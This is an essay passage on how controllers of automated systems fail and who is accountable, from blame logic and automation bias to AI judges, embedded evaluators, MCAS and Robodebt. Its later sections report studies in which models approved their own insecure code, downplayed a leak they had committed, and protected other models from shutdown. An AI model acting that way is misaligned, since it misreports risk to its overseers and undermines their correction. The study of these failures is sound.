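Lorini and Sartor use STIT logic, whose name is short for "seeing to it that". This logic represents the future as a branching tree. An agent's choice rules out some branches and leaves others open. In a common version of the logic, an agent sees to it that a violation occurs if it occurs on every branch that the agent's choice leaves open and was not inevitable beforehand. Let $H$ be the branches open before the choice, $C$ those that the choice leaves open, and $V$ those on which the violation occurs. Then the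 condition is

$$C \subseteq V \quad\text{and}\quad H \not\subseteq V$$

In *A STIT Logic for Reasoning About Social Influence* (2016), Lorini and Sartor model influence as the effect of one agent's choices on what another agent will rationally choose. Suppose a manager pays reviewers by the case and tells them nobody will check their work. A reviewer who cares only about money will approve everything. The reviewer has neglected a duty, but the manager brought this about, so both are responsible.

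The same logic can express a failure to prevent something. A controller could have prevented a violation if it had another choice, $C'$, that left no branch on which the violation occurs:

$$C' \cap V = \varnothing$$

An AI judge can prevent a violation directly, by blocking a command. An inspector who can't hold a factory's valve shut has to influence the factory, by making a fine so likely that dumping waste is unprofitable. For the inspector, $V$ should include only branches on which the factory acts rationally. Otherwise, because a factory might dump waste even at a loss, no fine would meet the condition and the inspector could never be to blame.

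This condition is too broad by itself, because a passer-by could have prevented many things. Criminal law usually punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act. Check norms and reaction norms give controllers such a duty. It also seems unfair to blame a controller that could not have known about the danger.

In the case of the deleted records, one engineer got an alert two seconds before the command ran. That engineer had a duty and knew of the danger, but could not have stopped the command. The engineer who had raised the threshold could have prevented the deletion, and is to blame if tests had shown what the new setting would let through. The judge could have returned "block", but there is little point in blaming it unless blame changes what it does, so it makes more sense to blame the people who can retrain or replace it.

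Shared power can leave nobody to blame. Suppose the company can replace the judge only if the heads of security and product both agree, and neither does. Neither meets the condition for blame, because neither could have replaced the judge alone, although they could have done it together. The company can avoid this by giving one of them both the power and the duty to decide.

Blame can also fall on someone who had almost no control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. A company that has a person approve a machine's decisions may get someone to blame without improving the decisions.

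### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

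Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Telling people about automation bias may not eliminate it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

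Experts also defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions alone were right for 70% of the last 40 mammograms, while the least experienced radiologists' results work out to about 62%, so using them to correct such a system would have made its ratings worse.

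But reviewers sometimes catch mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in a US county who decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation of the county's risk-scoring tool when a technical fault had caused it to show a wrong score. One likely reason is that they had other information, such as what the caller had said, whereas the radiologists were rating the same image that the AI system had supposedly rated.

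*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Having a person confirm each verdict of an AI judge may therefore make the verdicts worse, since Anthropic's judge blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's human testers did. A person is more useful for questions that the judge can't answer, such as what a user meant by "clean up the PR".

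In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before using the system. The mammogram results support this requirement, because nobody could have predicted from the radiologists' qualifications how often they would follow a wrong suggestion.

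### What accountability requires

A customer whose records the travel company has lost may want to know why. To answer, the company needs a record of the command, the evidence the judge had, the judge's verdict and version, and the threshold at the time. It also needs to know who last changed the threshold, or it can't tell whether that change led to the loss. The agents must not be able to edit any of this.

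A record of the verdict doesn't show why the judge reached it. A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict, so the company should test the explanation. If the explanation for approving the deletion is that a backup existed, engineers can rerun the case without any mention of a backup and see whether the verdict changes.

The customer also needs someone to appeal to who can change the result and will consider new evidence. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The right helps little if the reviewer only rereads the machine's decision, or if the person has to prove the machine wrong, as many people had to under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments.

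Finally, the company should name a person who is accountable for the judge and has the authority to change its threshold or switch it off. Without that authority, the person would only take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent. If the company won't accept responsibility, a court may force it to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

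But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company's own records may leave out what the company failed to notice. Accountability therefore also requires independent inspection. Companies and governments set up several new forms of it in 2026.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't reveal the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

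In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six evaluators have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing what they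 cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic chose METR to do the assessment but doesn't pay for it. METR accepts no compensation for this kind of work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

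Gyges wrote before Anthropic published the terms, and the lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but probably not without attracting attention. The comparison with banks is still weak because a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the systems that control them.

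OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

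OpenAI also restricts assessors' conversations with its staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it hard for employees to report problems in confidence. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

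Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This seems right based on the published terms.

### Audits, registers and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory through Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that from 2028, developers of the largest AI models with annual revenue above \$500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audit partly checks developers against their own rules, because each developer writes the safety framework it must follow. The public gets a redacted summary, and according to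 The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum penalty of \$3 million per violation. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the largest, so the penalty alone may not deter much.

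It is also unclear who can do these audits. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Bramwell (2026) says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist.

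California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, addresses a small part of this problem. It proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register and giving people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Clients could use the register to see who claims to be an auditor, and the state could collect complaints, but a register doesn't establish what a good audit is.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards the accord, which it may well have met in full, and the same assessment also counts towards a separate pledge that it has met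 only in part.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR takes no fee. Anthropic provides offices, equipment and access. | No public body. METR publishes its results. |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. | No public body. A board committee receives Transluce's full findings. |
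| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State officials receive the full report |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor's client | The client | The state would keep the register and receive complaints |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company makes its own arrangements | President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, which has no legal force |

In every row, the company under inspection picks its inspector. Changing who pays would not be enough to fix this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees that the banks pay, but the banks can't choose a more lenient examiner.

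An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a lot. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a new system that the researchers and the state's regulator tested on about half of 473 plants. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants reduced their pollution.

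A state could combine Illinois's audits with a register like California's and assign auditors in the same way, with developers paying into a fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can put another probe in a chimney, but two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

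## How controllers have departed from their role

The Gujarat auditors under-reported pollution while the plants they inspected were paying them. A pollution meter with a blocked inlet would also have under-reported it, with no payment involved. The three views disagree, secondly, about whether agency in a controller adds or removes risk. Defenders of fixed mechanisms can say that only an agent takes bribes, and defenders of judgement can answer that it takes an agent to notice when a rule has stopped making sense. Bengio and his colleagues hope to build a controller that has an agent's understanding but no aims of its own.

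Controllers go wrong in at least three ways. Some misread the situation, like a referee who mistakes a legal move for an illegal one. Some apply a bad rule faithfully, like a park keeper who turns away an ambulance because the sign forbids vehicles. Others put something else before their role, like a referee who sees a friend cheat and says nothing. Only this last failure seems to require an agent, because the controller must have another aim to put before its role. Disasters often involve more than one of these failures, since the people who build and run a controller can fail in different ways from the controller.

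### MCAS and a misaligned sensor

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software included MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) describes as a feature for preventing stalls. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. MCAS therefore enforced a rule, roughly that the nose must not rise too far, by moving the small wing at the tail to push the nose down.

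MCAS took the angle from a single sensor. On Flight 610 that sensor was misaligned and falsely reported a steep angle, so the software pushed the nose down (Los Angeles Times, 2019). When the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS was still receiving the false reading and pushed the nose down again.

This was a misreading that required no agency. An approaching stall and a misaligned sensor gave MCAS the same observation but called for opposite responses, so it failed Alglave and Cousot's condition for a guard that is always right. A person with only that reading would have failed it too. But the aircraft had a second sensor, which MCAS did not use. Comparing the two would have shown that one was wrong, though not which one. That would have been enough, because MCAS could have done nothing whenever they disagreed. Boeing's revised software, which is still a fixed mechanism, works this way.

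The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But according to the Indonesian investigators' report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, that crew did not log the continuous stall warning or the checklist they had used. The next crew therefore didn't know what had happened, and nobody had trained them to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

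Boeing had counted on pilots to correct such a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, based on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing also hadn't considered what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated when it shouldn't. Pilots used their judgement to correct the mechanism one day but failed to correct it the next, in large part because the two crews knew different things.

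Bellamy (2019) counts 89 findings in the investigators' report and no single cause. Besides the sensor, the investigators criticised the airline's reporting and training, and flaws in design and certification for which Boeing and the FAA shared responsibility. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, before Boeing had changed the software, killing 157 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than \$2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge in the United States, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. The deception Boeing admitted to was a different kind of failure from the software's, because MCAS couldn't mislead anyone on purpose.

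### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking enforces the rule that a car must not hit what is in front of it. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a US standard published in the Federal Register, requires the brakes to engage when a collision is imminent. The system must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for collisions with other vehicles. The standard also includes two tests for false alarms, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it passes between two parked cars.

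Real roads offer many more ways to be fooled. Truck drivers have told regulators about braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its investigations and a recent recall give some idea of the scale:

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports of false braking | Alleged crashes | Latest known status |
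|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 2.99 million | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | Investigation widened in 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | About 295,000 | 475 | 3 | Investigation pending in December 2025 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | Not given | Hundreds | 24, one of them fatal | Investigation still open in November 2026 |
| Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks | Over 6,000 | 8 | None given; no reported injuries | Recall in November 2026 |
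| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Investigation closed in June 2026 |

The Tesla figures concern adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) treats this system as separate from emergency braking. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

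All the crash figures are based on allegations, and the crashes may turn out to have other causes. For the larger Honda investigation, NHTSA combined several sources and removed duplicates to arrive at 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. The number of vehicles comes from Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. The figures also exclude the collisions that the brakes prevented, which NHTSA's administrator calls "countless", so they can't show whether the systems do more harm than good.

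A needless stop isn't even always a mistake. Suppose a system estimates a probability $p$ that a collision is coming. Let $C$ be the cost of failing to brake before a collision and $F$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice if

$$p \;\geq\; \frac{F}{C+F}$$

If a collision is 49 times as bad as a needless stop, the system should brake whenever the probability of a collision reaches 2%. Of the stops it makes at exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 will be needless. A careful human driver who had the same estimates and weighed the two outcomes the same way would make the same stops.

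This makes it hard to say which kind of failure a false alarm is. A system that mistakes a shadow for a truck has misread the road, but one that brakes after correctly estimating a 2% risk has followed its rule. If that stop causes a crash behind the car, the fault may lie with whoever set the threshold. The driver can't tell the two cases apart. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records that Honda thought some customers had misunderstood the system, and that many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or called it normal operation. The braking may well have been normal operation, but that doesn't answer the owners' complaint if the threshold was wrong.

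The driver can sometimes stop these systems, though not always in time. One complaint that the Etzionis cited in Communications of the ACM was that the brakes held a car in a straight line while its driver tried to steer. Otherwise, control lies with manufacturers, who can change the software, and with NHTSA, which can press for a recall. This controller is unusual in that the regulator wants it used more widely. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to give major carmakers until September 2031 to meet the 2024 standard. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

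### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme started from the reasonable rule that people who are overpaid welfare must repay the excess. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

Entitlement depended on each fortnight's earnings, but the scheme relied on income totals from the tax office that covered longer periods. Its program averaged that income across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the program calculated a debt, and the person had to show that it was wrong, often with payslips several years old.

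Suppose a student works for half the year at A\$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then studies for the other half, earns nothing and receives a benefit of A\$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A\$300 that someone earns in a fortnight. She was entitled to every payment. But the program gives her an income of A\$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and concludes that each payment was too high by

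$$0.5 \times (1000 - 300) = 350$$

dollars. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A\$4,550, when she owes nothing. The numbers are invented, but the author of an expert report for the official inquiry describes the same problem in The Conversation. Averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without full-time jobs and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

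The program correctly detected gaps between averaged and reported income, and it applied its rule to everyone alike. The rule was bad because such a gap is weak evidence of an overpayment, and the department treated it as proof. An official who checked each case by hand could have telephoned the student's employer. This supports the defenders of judgement, although an instruction to ask for pay records before raising any debt would have achieved much the same.

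A predictor without goals would not have solved the problem either, because its answer would have depended on which question the department chose to ask. It would have assigned near certainty to the student's averaged income being higher than her reported income, but a much lower probability to her having received too much money.

A mechanism also repeats its mistake in every similar case. Mortgage Business reports that under the scheme, the government demanded A\$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. It wrongly recovered more than A\$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

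Several bodies had the chance to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. But the department could concede one person's case and keep averaging income in everyone else's. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government kept the scheme until November 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful.

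In 2020 the government settled a class action for A\$1.2 billion and reduced the averaged debts to zero. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then investigated the scheme. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to SBS, and in a sealed chapter she referred some individuals for possible civil or criminal action.

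The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces Holmes's preface, in which she writes that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, but was startled by the many other failures. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Keeping it legal was part of their role, but some of them evidently put budget savings or their ministers' approval first. The program couldn't have put another goal first, but it also couldn't have objected to the scheme, as the officials could.

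### Judges of their own work

It is harder to tell a misreading from a divided loyalty when the judge is an AI. Developers sometimes ask a coding agent to review its own code because this is cheap and easy to set up. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate their own actions more leniently. They held an action fixed, such as a code change or an email, and varied how it reached the model rating it. In the baseline, it appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply.

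In one experiment, the models fixed software problems and rated how likely their fixes were to be correct. The software's own tests determined which fixes worked. When the models rated fixes in a new conversation, they rated the working fix above the broken one in 99% of pairs, counting ties as half (the AUROC). This fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's previous turn and 89% when the model rated it in the same reply. In these two cases, the models gave failed fixes higher ratings but hardly changed their ratings of working ones.

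Khullar and colleagues also gave models code containing hidden instructions to do something insecure, and kept only the cases where a model obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve its own insecure code in the same conversation as in a new one. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

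Loyalty isn't the likeliest explanation of this leniency, because telling a model that it had written some code usually moved its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the leniency. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people defend decisions they have already made, and they stress that it arises in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A developer can largely avoid it by moving the action to a new conversation, but may not notice the problem, because judges that rated other models' fixes in the same formats still got 99% of pairs right. Tests on a fixed set of code the model didn't write therefore make self-review look safer than it is.

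It is less clear whether models also favour their own work without such a cue. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need an independent standard of quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, measures how much more a judge favours a related model's output than human raters do, then subtracts the corresponding difference for six unrelated judges. In most pairings, the judge still favoured the related model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length rated their own answers higher than a reference standard justified.

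Judges can favour their own output even when they grade with a detailed checklist, which leaves less to taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve judges with such checklists and computed a ratio that shows roughly how much more likely a judge is to wrongly credit its own output than another model's. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias. Judges are known to favour texts they find predictable, whoever wrote them. Among the texts most predictable to a judge, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for medical questions.

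Other studies found little or no overall self-preference. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation, compared three judges on the same responses and found only a small preference for models from the judge's own company, nearly all of it from Google's judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges chose between answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine favoured the other model's.

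Some judges seem to prefer their own work on some tasks, but the preference is not always large. A preference shared by all models could matter more. If every judge favors text written by AI systems, replacing a judge with one from another company won't remove the bias, and *M-GATE*'s comparison can't detect it, because it measures only how judges differ from one another.

### Models that protect other models

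*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* makes a stronger claim, that models will put another model's survival before their instructions. It reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model without being told to, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. If an AI judge behaved this way towards the agent it oversees, it would overlook that agent's violations to protect it.

One objection is that the tests were artificial. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a test set in a fictional company called OpenBrain. Stories about machines that resist being switched off are common in the text that models learn from, and a model placed in such a story may continue it in the expected way. The 99% rate is also the highest among many conditions, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary work. Khullar and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their experiments were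 short and simple compared with the long tasks that agents now carry out.

A defender of the results could reply that a judge at work may also meet a situation that resembles a story.

 

An artificial test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers are unsure what causes this one. They suggest that models may have picked up the human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). The behaviour was stronger towards models that had cooperated in the past. That is hard to explain as a misreading, since past cooperation doesn't affect whether an instruction to shut a model down is valid.

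This suggests a way to tell the two failures apart. Give a judge the same evidence twice and change only what will happen to the other model after the verdict. If $v(e,c)$ is the verdict on evidence $e$ when the consequence is $c$, a judge that keeps to its role should satisfy

$$v(e,c) = v(e,c')$$

for any two consequences that the rule doesn't mention. A judge that misreads the evidence can still pass this test, because it makes the same mistake both times. A judge that approves the code only when a refusal would get its author deleted fails it. The qualification about the rule is necessary, because some rules tell the controller to consider consequences, as when a taxi is carrying a sick passenger.

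### Which failures need an agent

| Failure | Examples | Needs an agent? | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the situation | MCAS; a car that brakes for a shadow; probably a model that overrates its own code | No | Better evidence, or a new conversation |
| Applying a bad rule faithfully | Robodebt's program; brakes with a badly chosen threshold | No | Someone who can see the harm and change the rule |
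| Putting something else before the role | Officials who ignored legal advice; perhaps models that protect other models | Yes | Different incentives, replacement or retraining |

A controller without agency is not necessarily safer. The two failures that don't require an agent contributed to hundreds of deaths in the 737 MAX and hundreds of thousands of false debts in Australia. In both cases, the designers relied on people to catch the mechanism's mistakes without giving them adequate means to do so. The pilots could have stopped MCAS but lacked the information they needed. Robodebt's victims often knew that their debts were wrong but lacked the payslips to prove it or the power to end the scheme. Agency removes risk only when the agent has the information, time and authority to act.

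The risk is greater when the agent also has something to gain. This is familiar in people, and the bribery condition shows how large the gain has to be. "Gain" may not be the right word for AI judges, since a model that protects another because it is imitating human loyalty may not actually want anything. The code it wrongly approves is just as dangerous, but retraining is more likely to fix the problem than offering a reward.

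### Drift

A controller that works well at first can also go wrong after a change. If it keeps learning, it can depart from its role just as the systems it oversees can. Even if it doesn't learn, an update may change its behavior.

Tesla's cruise control, for example, stopped combining radar with cameras in mid-2021 and began to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the data on false braking fit the timing of this change. It had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the middle of February 2022. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March. Incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints also rose with news coverage, so they measure the problem only roughly. The system's task stayed the same throughout, but the evidence it used and the way it interpreted that evidence changed.

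A small change can be enough to make a controller depart from its role. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the radar software in the recalled Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks failed to save a setting and went back to a default. The default placed the radar further to the left than it really was, so a truck could brake for a slow vehicle in the next lane.

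Updates meant as repairs don't always work either. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that it had updated all its affected cars to stop them from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that update, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The cars are governed agents, not controllers, but a controller's repair could fail in the same way if its developers announce it and don't check it in use.

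Retraining an AI judge can also make it too lenient, depending on where the new training data come from. Users approve almost everything because they pay little attention, so a judge retrained on the requests they approved would learn to do the same. If the company instead used the judge's own past verdicts, the next version would learn any leniency in them.

Changing the rules can cause drift even if nobody changes the controller's training. When a standard requires cars to avoid more collisions at higher speeds and the sensors stay the same, engineers may have to let the brakes engage at a lower probability of a collision, which causes more needless stops. With a language model, the side effects are harder to foresee. The model reads the whole policy at once, so a new sentence about deleting customer records might also change its verdicts on emails.

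Fixed rules have an advantage here because Progent's solver can prove that a new policy permits nothing the old one didn't. Nobody can prove this for a new version of an AI judge, so developers have to run both versions on test cases and compare the results. They would need about 680 violations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need somewhat fewer if both versions judged the same violations. In a sample the size of Anthropic's 52 cases, the same rise would mean two or three more misses, which chance could easily produce.
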